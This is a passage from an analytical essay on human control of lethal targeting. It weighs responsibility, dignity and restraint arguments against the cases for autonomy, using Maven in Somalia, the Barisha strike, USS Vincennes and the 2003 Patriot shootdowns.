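3. Software applies criteria that its makers or its training data fixed before the attack.

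If all three are true, a person who knows the circumstances has to judge each attack.

A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and telling which may require knowing whose turn it is to use the water. A commander deciding whether to destroy a launcher parked next to a bakery faces a different choice at seven in the morning, when people are queuing outside, than at nine, when they have gone. No formula determines how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying the launcher. In its commentary on the proportionality rule, the Red Cross tells commanders to rely on common sense and good faith.

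The third premise is more doubtful than it was ten years ago. A machine-learning system does not work from a written list of criteria, and a current language model could probably guess from the hour and the queue that the building is a bakery. If reading context is mostly pattern recognition, software may come to do it better than a tired lieutenant.

Defenders of the argument can reply that recognition is only part of the task. Engineers can train software to count the people in the queue because someone can check the count, but nobody can check in the same way whether destroying the launcher is worth five of their lives. A model trained on what past commanders chose would reproduce their choices, including the ones they came to regret. So the argument is strong for weighing lives but weaker for identifying objects. It has almost no force when a gun fires at incoming rockets over an empty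 field, because there is very little to weigh.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that decision aids can limit or even exclude human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They base this argument on Israel's reported use of such tools.

Speed is a further problem. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, observes that training can speed up gut-level responses, up to a point, but not slow, reflective reasoning, though she notes that the division between the two is controversial. Weighing lives seems to need reflective reasoning. If so, a commander with half as much time can't make up the difference with practice.

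### Responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. People blame a machine's operator for what it does because the operator controls it and can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns can change how it behaves after it leaves the factory, and at some point neither the operator nor the maker can predict it well enough to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. His argument runs roughly as follows:

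1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets in ways that its programmers and commanders can't fully predict or control.
3. It would be unfair to blame programmers who disclosed this risk, or a commander who didn't choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine.
4. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and armies should not use the weapon.

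Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but can't take full responsibility for what they do.

The third premise understates the commander's responsibility. An officer who fires artillery into fog knows that some shells will miss, and is responsible for taking that risk even though chance determines where each shell lands. The same could be true of an officer who launches an autonomous weapon after studying how often it picks the wrong target.

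Devitt develops this idea into a procedure modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before a deployment, a commander would write an "advance control directive" stating what an autonomous system may do and in which circumstances. To prepare, the commander would watch the system in simulations, slowed down for systems that react faster than people can think and sped up for ones that drift through the ocean for weeks. The commander could then reflect on the system's choices without the pressure of a battle. Devitt presents this as a method to explore and doesn't set out the legal or ethical limits that a real directive would need.

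By her own conditions, a person is blameworthy only if they could decide freely, knew enough, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. The method would struggle where consequences are hard to foresee. A commander can foresee what a well-tested gun will do when it guards a ship at sea, but in a city the tests cover less of what might happen, and the commander knows only in a general way that something could go wrong. The medical comparison is also flawed, because patients sign for risks to themselves, while commanders would be signing for risks to strangers who never agreed to them.

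Sparrow's argument supports the rule that somebody must know enough about what a system will do to answer for using it, but probably not the stronger rule that a human must choose every target. Even the weaker rule allows for accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a missile veering off course because of a hidden crack.

#### The moral crumple zone

With a decision aid, an officer always approves the strike, but this may not close the responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

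One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the blame went to the pilots. She points to the role of automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve a strike on the truck from the earlier examples, and the call-sign table that marks it as a launcher is wrong. She couldn't have foreseen the mistake, so by Devitt's conditions she doesn't deserve the blame, but her name is on the approval. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, investigators have to ask who built it and who sent it. In this case they can stop at her, and the people who maintained the table, bought the software and set the pace of approvals never have to explain themselves. In this respect,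 a badly run decision aid could weaken accountability more than an openly autonomous weapon would.

That isn't a good reason to remove the officer. Elish's point implies that blame should follow control, so an army has to work out in advance who controls what. Before switching a system on, it could name the person who answers for each threshold, each source record and the number of targets per hour. But when 40 people share responsibility for a strike, each can blame the other 39. Naming who answers for each setting gives some protection against this, because an inquiry can then ask one person why the threshold was 60 that day.

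### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that humans may not delegate the authority to kill. Their reasoning differs in detail, but a common version is:

1. Killing someone without recognising them as a person, and without weighing the reasons for and against their death, wrongs them in addition to killing them.
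2. A machine can measure a person but can't recognise them in this sense.
3. So a machine that chooses whom to kill wrongs its victim, even if it chose a lawful target.

Better software would not answer the argument about dignity, as it could answer worries about accuracy. The argument applies only to attacks on people, so it does not cover shooting down an unmanned missile.

Ordinary warfare poses a difficulty for this argument. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away doesn't know who is in it, yet few people think he wrongs those soldiers in a way that a rifleman would not. Defenders of the argument can accept that shelling has the same moral defect, but then they are condemning much of modern warfare. Or they can say that the gunner considered the people in the trench as a group, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench may have done the same.

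The dignity argument also faces a difficulty when machine targeting would kill fewer people. If human targeting in some campaign would kill 20 bystanders and machine targeting 10, an absolute ban on machine targeting would let ten more people die so that the other ten were killed by a human's decision instead of a machine's. The ten additional people would surely object. Giving dignity some weight is more plausible than letting it override everything else, and it should weigh most when software picks out individuals by their habits.

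#### Whether approving a list is enough

Asaro, quoted by Devitt, requires that the person who verifies targets and starts an attack have training, information and "sufficient time to be deliberative". Whether approving a list of targets meets that standard depends on what people did before they approved it.

A commander who gets a scored list of 200 suspected fighters and approves everyone above 80 has considered only their scores. One who scrolls through the names has read them, but still has no reason for any particular death beyond the score. The same is true of an officer who only listens for a man's voice, as unnamed Israeli officers said they did with Lavender. An analyst who spends an afternoon on one man's file, looks for signs that he isn't a fighter, and writes down why the army should kill him has considered that man.

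Even this doesn't help the people next door to the target. The most careful staff will still enter them as an estimate, say "four civilians", without knowing their names. Taken strictly, the dignity argument rules out nearly any strike expected to kill bystanders, with or without software. Most of its supporters don't go that far, so they need to explain why it is enough to consider the neighbours as a group but not the target. They could answer that the army is trying to kill the target and would prefer to spare the neighbours.

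### Restraint

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre outside Moscow when the satellite warning system indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

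The case supports the argument that people in the chain of command will stop some false alarms that an automatic system would act on. Warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect. A person can use knowledge the system lacks to notice that an alarm makes no sense, and a person who understands the stakes has a strong motive to look for another explanation.

Petrov's decision shows that an officer can recognise a false alarm, but it is very poor evidence of how often officers do. Even if he had been drawn at random, one success would fit any true rate from about 2.5 to 100 per cent. But he wasn't drawn at random. People tell his story because he was right, just as they tell that of the USS Vincennes because of its crew's mistake. How much he prevented is also uncertain, since his job was to report the alarm and others would have decided whether to retaliate.

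The advantage of having a human in 1983 was that Petrov could handle a failure the designers hadn't foreseen. His reasons could now be written as a few lines of code that ignore any attack with fewer than 50 missiles unless radar confirms it. But nobody had written those lines then, and they would cover only that one failure.

The Petrov case is also a poor guide to targeting, because the odds are different. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. There will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, so an officer who doubts every alarm will nearly always be right. A targeting tool, by contrast, might be right about 900 of 1,000 nominations. An officer who doubted all of them would be wrong nine times in ten and would soon stop doubting. Petrov also had a second, independent source in the ground radar. Officers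 are more likely to show restraint when doubt is reasonable and a source outside the tool can confirm it, and an army can arrange for such a source.

### Whether a fuller picture saves civilians

All four arguments are about the person making the choice. Supporters of decision aids also claim that the software gives this person a fuller picture and that fewer civilians die as a result.

A decision aid could plausibly reduce civilian deaths. If the software finds a school bus behind a launcher, the commander can wait for the bus to pass. But this works only if the software looks for civilians as well as targets, and if commanders act on what it finds. Total deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If an aid cuts average civilian deaths per strike by 30 per cent but the army carries out twice as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 40 per cent.

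The advocates' public evidence is thin. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that a Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it quotes no figures from the company. The Cipher Brief, discussing Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes founder Drew Cukor's belief that the United States has a moral duty to use data better. The duty it describes is to American troops, who had suffered from friendly fire and missed signals. Lawfare recounts an early success from the same book, in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes during a live raid after every human screener had missed them. However, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, and finding a hidden person protects civilians only if someone then works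 out who it is.

#### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) is the most direct attempt to test the claim. It uses records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from military action. Airwars's records of US operations in Somalia go back to 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on official US statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts, and internal military documents that journalists obtained.

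Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the version of the article that Airwars published. The comparison covers the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the last row follows from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
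|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

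The share of harmful strikes may have changed partly by chance. If the fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, the share rose by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

The larger problem is that Washington loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. In early 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, says the changes lowered the threshold for drone strikes, moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command, and relaxed the required certainty about civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US forces could now attack anyone they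 judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab; previously, the person also had to threaten the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Any of these changes could produce more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

The new rules applied for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period. Treating those months separately would be a better test. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, Maven can't have started the rise.

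Units that received Maven also didn't always use it. Lawfare reports that special operators who got the software early on found it useless and disconnected it, and came to see some value in it only later, with a contractor's help. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't tell which ones involved Maven. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

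The later record suggests that policy affects the number of strikes more than Maven does. The United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and 190 since Trump's return, according to Guardian figures cited by Al Jazeera. Maven improved and spread across the US military throughout Biden's term, while strikes in Somalia fell by three-quarters.

The counts are disputed. US Africa Command admits to killing six Somali civilians in all its years of operations, Al Jazeera reports, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170. Strikes are also hard to attribute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks, and that the military rarely reports ground actions. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis that found 74 airstrikes from January 2016 to October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported",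 while Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces in nearly the same period. If observers became better at attributing strikes to the United States after 2017, part of the recorded rise would reflect that improvement.

So the comparison doesn't show whether Maven caused deaths or prevented them. A tool that finds targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but deaths per strike might have risen further without it. Shabibi draws the more modest conclusion that nothing in the record supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that conclusion holds up.

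The early software may not have been able to do so. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts.

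#### The Barisha strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike.

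The vehicle was a van, and its surviving passenger, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press by the shortest route. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the next minute from a military report that NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just been fighting, then turn towards the compound. They watched it for 165 metres without trying to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, which at 15 miles per hour gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The next shots hit the van. When the men ran, US forces fired at them again. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand and later part of the arm.

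The Pentagon concluded that the men were enemy fighters who had ignored a warning. A pilot reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons on board, but the military could not establish what had exploded, according to its own report. An official withdrew the early claim that someone had fired from the van. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, calls the strike a misidentification. The Zomia Center, which advocates for victims, has receipts showing that Barakat had taken olives to a press in the days before the strike.

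If Manson's account is right, the software worked. Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, much as it had detected the person in the bushes. But the troops knew only that a van was coming towards them, and they assumed the rest. In terms of Mica Endsley's levels of awareness, the software improved their perception but not their understanding. At 15 miles per hour, the van took about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and an earlier warning shot might have given the driver time to stop.

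The strike also poses a problem for the argument from restraint, because a human commander made the choice, troops on the ground could see the van, and nobody held back. They had reasons for fear that Petrov didn't have, including a gunfight moments earlier and colleagues 344 metres up the road.

Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that the military's 14-page review found no civilian harm. Investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. The Pentagon later reopened the case, and Barakat told NPR (2024) that he had waited five years for someone to acknowledge the mistake. Officials have not released the result of the second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, seven years after the strike, when Manson's book appeared.

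## The arguments for letting the machine decide

People made every decision in the Barisha strike, and it still went wrong. Supporters of weapons that fire without human approval argue that a machine would sometimes do better. Their arguments concern speed, lost radio links, consistency and competition between armies.

### Speed

The argument from speed runs as follows:

1. Some attacks arrive so fast that the defender has only seconds to fire.
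2. Nobody can make an informed decision in that time.
3. Software can classify the attack and fire in time, and its mistakes will cost fewer lives than the missiles that would otherwise get through.
4. So the software should fire without waiting for a person.

Suppose an anti-ship missile is skimming the waves towards a ship at about 850 metres a second. The curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is roughly 25 kilometres away, and it then arrives in about 29 seconds. The ship's computers take five seconds to track and classify it, the ship's interceptors average 1,000 metres a second, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out.

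| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missile comes over the horizon |
| 5 | The software finishes classifying it |
| 18.5 | Last chance to launch an interceptor that meets it 5 kilometres out |
| 23.5 | The missile is 5 kilometres away |
| 29.4 | The missile hits the ship |

The crew has 13.5 seconds, which is enough for an officer to read the symbol, ask one question, hear the answer and give the order, provided everyone is already looking at the right screen. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has 2.25 seconds for each.

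Waiting for a person's approval also leaves the ship without time for a second shot. Suppose it takes two seconds to see that an interceptor has missed. To have time to fire again, the ship must launch its first interceptor no later than 5.5 seconds after detection, which is half a second after the software finishes. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the other, losing the second shot raises the chance that the missile gets through from 9 to 30 per cent. The ship could launch two interceptors at once, but then it would run out sooner.

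The first two premises are hard to deny in such cases. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts them for ballistic missiles and for attacks by many missiles at once, although he is otherwise sceptical of automation in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. He is an engineering psychologist who worked on the system over more than 35 years.

People can still make many of the decisions beforehand. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how the crew of a ship with the Aegis combat system prepares for a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and writes packages of rules for automatic and semi-automatic firing, which the captain can activate. How well those rules work depends on how accurately the board guesses what will be in the sky.

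The third premise depends on that too. Nearly everything that flies at a ship at 850 metres a second over an empty sea is a missile, but much of what the radar picks up over a busy air base is friendly.

### Lost links

If a drone needs its operator's approval to strike, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link between them. Jamming has brought down thousands of drones in Ukraine, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which relays a Reuters report. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that without AI guidance there was "absolutely no way" he would have reached it.

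Ukraine's main response to jamming has been to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small explosive drone whose onboard computer takes over for the final 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, a human chooses the target, and the drone continues toward it if jamming cuts the link.

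Long-range drones similarly navigate without GPS by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026)). According to Trench Art, AI guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front.

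The technology has had embarrassing failures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By early 2025 both sides had turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and movement but keeps the operator in control until impact, so autonomy isn't the only way to counter jamming.

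The argument from lost links is strong when a person has already picked the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and it only has to carry out the choice the pilot has just made. The argument is much weaker when the drone has to find its own target. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, develops an error on the way and becomes a threat to friendly troops or civilians. At 150 kilometres an hour, that flight takes 80 minutes, and nobody has seen what will be in front of the camera at the end.

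Some drones already work this way. In *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 opinion article, McAuliffe reports that Russia's V2U selects its own targets and that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. She also describes a Russian strike in July that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had picked the general area, and software had picked the exact point to hit. Ukraine claims to have used a drone in Crimea that chose its targets without contact with a pilot, but hasn't mass-produced it.

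There are no reliable counts of drones with AI guidance. McAuliffe thinks they make up a small percentage of the millions the two sides have used. When CSIS published *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, full autonomy was still an aspiration for Ukraine, and people still oversaw decisions to engage.

Every drone lost to jamming matters to a country under invasion, but the loss has to be weighed against what the drone might find besides its target. A drone that searches an abandoned strip of front line for tanks puts few civilians at risk compared with one that searches a city.

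### Consistency

A machine is not afraid, tired or vengeful. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that machines could therefore one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for clearer evidence when a frightened soldier would shoot. At Barisha, an unmanned sentry could have let the van come closer.

The claim that calm gives machines an advantage is about what future machines could do, and it holds only if they can tell fighters from civilians.

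Consistency also means that every copy of a program makes the same mistake. If 100 officers each assess one farm vehicle of a certain kind, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher, they will wrongly attack about five. A program that always makes that mistake will attack all 100. Supporters of machine decisions can reply that engineers need to fix the program only once, whereas an army has to retrain every officer. But an enemy may find the flaw first. Feldman and colleagues warn that there is often only one "best" model for a given task, and that relying on it creates a single point of failure that an adversary can study.

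Taking emotion out of the decision to fire also removes some restraint. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire because they feel pity or disgust, but a machine would carry out a criminal order. Emotion can still influence the decision, because the people who set the machine's thresholds for firing may be as angry or frightened as any soldier.

Commanders can also get much of the benefit while keeping the decision themselves. Software is unaffected by fear and can show a frightened officer that an aircraft is climbing. Arkin answers that the officer may not take this in, because people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe. He lists this "scenario fulfilment" among the human failings that a robot would avoid, and gives the Vincennes as an example.

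### Competition

Another argument draws on John Boyd's theory that the faster side wins. If two forces are otherwise equal and one waits for human approval before each shot, the other will shoot first. An army that requires approval will therefore either lose or drop the requirement.

Feldman and colleagues compare this to unarmed combat. Fighters first circle and assess each other, then strike by trained reflex, because anyone who stops to think leaves an opening. Feldman and colleagues expect machines to take over the striking first and eventually the assessment. People would become supervisors and finally "killswitch" operators, unless a treaty prevents it.

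How much an army gains by dropping human approval depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a unit needs ten minutes to find a launcher, five to identify it, one to approve the strike and four to hit it. Removing the approval saves one minute out of 20. Finding the launcher twice as fast would save five, and a decision aid can help with that. The delay for approval matters much more when the other steps take only seconds, as they do in missile defence and may come to do in drone fights.

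The argument also predicts what armies will do, but it does not show that doing it would be wise. Two navies facing each other in a crisis may each feel safer with their weapons on automatic, whatever the other does. But if both switch to automatic, one false radar track could start a battle before anyone discovers the error, so both have a reason to agree not to automate.

Hepworth and colleagues make a more moderate case. They think that "meaningful human control", the usual demand in debates on autonomous weapons, implies managing machines in too much detail and will hold armies back as machines become more capable. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on the philosophy of mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

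One person can't steer 200 drones, so armies that use them in such numbers will have to delegate some decisions to machines. But a commander trusts a lieutenant because she knows how he has behaved before, can ask him what he understood and can hold him to account afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues examine whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No".

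### Beyond incoming missiles

The need for speed does very little to justify letting a machine decide, except in defending ships, bases and cities against munitions in flight. An officer may have minutes to decide whether to strike a truck that could drive off, and days if the target is a building. The risk of losing communications with a weapon does apply to attacks, but it mainly justifies letting the weapon complete an attack that a person has already started.

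The arguments from consistency and competition could justify automating almost any strike, but they have the least evidence behind them. The consistency argument holds only if the software judges people and places well, and the competition argument holds only in a fight where waiting for approval is what slows an army down. Neither supports an automatic strike on a building that planners have had on file for ten years. The two best-documented cases both come from air defence, where the argument for automation ought to be strongest.

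### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew decided to fire about seven minutes after detecting the plane. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and the comments two senior commanders attached to it describe the sequence of errors. A sailor checking the aircraft's transponder picked up, just once, a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment was still set to the area around the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered the track as an F-14 in the Aegis system.

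Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Towards the end he was shouting, and the airliner was above 13,000 feet. The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats had the same readout in front of him but passed the reports on without checking it. He told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them".

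Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He also wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". People had put the "F-14" label in the system, and the crew ignored an altitude reading rather than a recommendation. These findings don't fit the inference Kahn and colleagues draw, that the machine was right and the people were wrong.

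Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its rules. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and didn't answer warnings. American ships in the Gulf had standing instructions to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A program that fired on any such track would also have shot down flight 655, probably earlier, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited until the aircraft was about nine miles away. A program that also required the target to be descending would not have fired, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

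Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, given everything else Rogers faced. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Both men were judging their own forces. Shortly after the shootdown, Crowe had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that neither was true (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

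The case also shows the limits of giving people more time. Rogers knew about the aircraft for about four minutes but spent most of that time on the gunboats, and Crist put his real decision window at under a minute. The crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and looking at the altitude takes one or two seconds. A better display might have helped more than an extra minute, since the large screens Rogers watched did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking at a way to add that information.

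The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. So a human could identify the aircraft correctly from the data, at least on a ship that wasn't in a gunfight.

Better screens haven't ended such errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although one of the aircrews had radioed "Stop shooting at us" (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the shootdown preventable and cited physiological and psychological factors that may have impaired the crew's understanding. The delay suggests that a human supervisor may not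 stop an automatic weapon in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The errors in the Patriot cases began with the machine. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, but Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets.

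On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how this happened. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio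 relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning this isolation rather than automatic fire.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had instilled automation bias in them by training them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

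Commanders responded by adding a human check. They put launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April that check failed. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the command post, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

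Central Command's public summary differs on one point. In it, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile (The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004)). The summary gives no reason for the misidentification (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Hawley wrote 14 years later, but he had worked on the Army's study of the accidents, and his version explains more. In both versions, the director's order released the missiles, but if Hawley is right, the director didn't know he was making that decision.

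Patriot's automation had some success. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the missiles did any damage.

The trouble was that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down aircraft on two of these flights, or about 0.005 per cent. Yet two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. When real targets are that rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft makes a large share of the shots wrong. If the same software had faced 500 real missiles and 50 friendly flights, it would have seemed highly accurate because nearly all its shots would have been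 at missiles.

The board asked for more operator control. An Army briefing had already recommended manual operation in 2003 and acknowledged that Patriot had too often failed to identify aircraft in tests in the region (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). After the second accident, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

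### Removing the nominal approver

Hawley concluded from these cases that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience officials considered the requirement met even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

If so, an approver who agrees with everything doesn't change any outcomes. She still delays the response by seconds, and in missile defence that delay can kill people. She also gives false comfort, because engineers leave a flaw in place expecting a person to catch it, and generals cite her as proof of control. When something goes wrong, investigators blame her. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted. On this argument, it would be more honest to remove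 the approver and test the weapon as the automatic system it already is.

The same facts support leaving the decision to a person. If the approver is useless because she lacks time, outside information and the authority to refuse, an army can give her all three.

Which conclusion is right depends on how much harm comes from approving a wrong recommendation and how much from blocking a right one. Suppose a mediocre approver reviews 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. She stops two of the wrong ones, but by hesitating she also blocks ten of the 980 right ones. In missile defence, if each wrong shot kills two aircrew and each missile that gets through kills 20 people, she saves four lives and loses 200. For planned strikes on buildings, suppose each wrong strike kills 50 civilians and a blocked strike can go ahead the next day. She then saves 100 lives and delays ten strikes. If the army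 gives her the time and means to catch 16 of the 20 errors, she saves 800 lives. In missile defence, catching 16 errors would save only 32 lives, and she couldn't catch that many with 13 seconds to decide.

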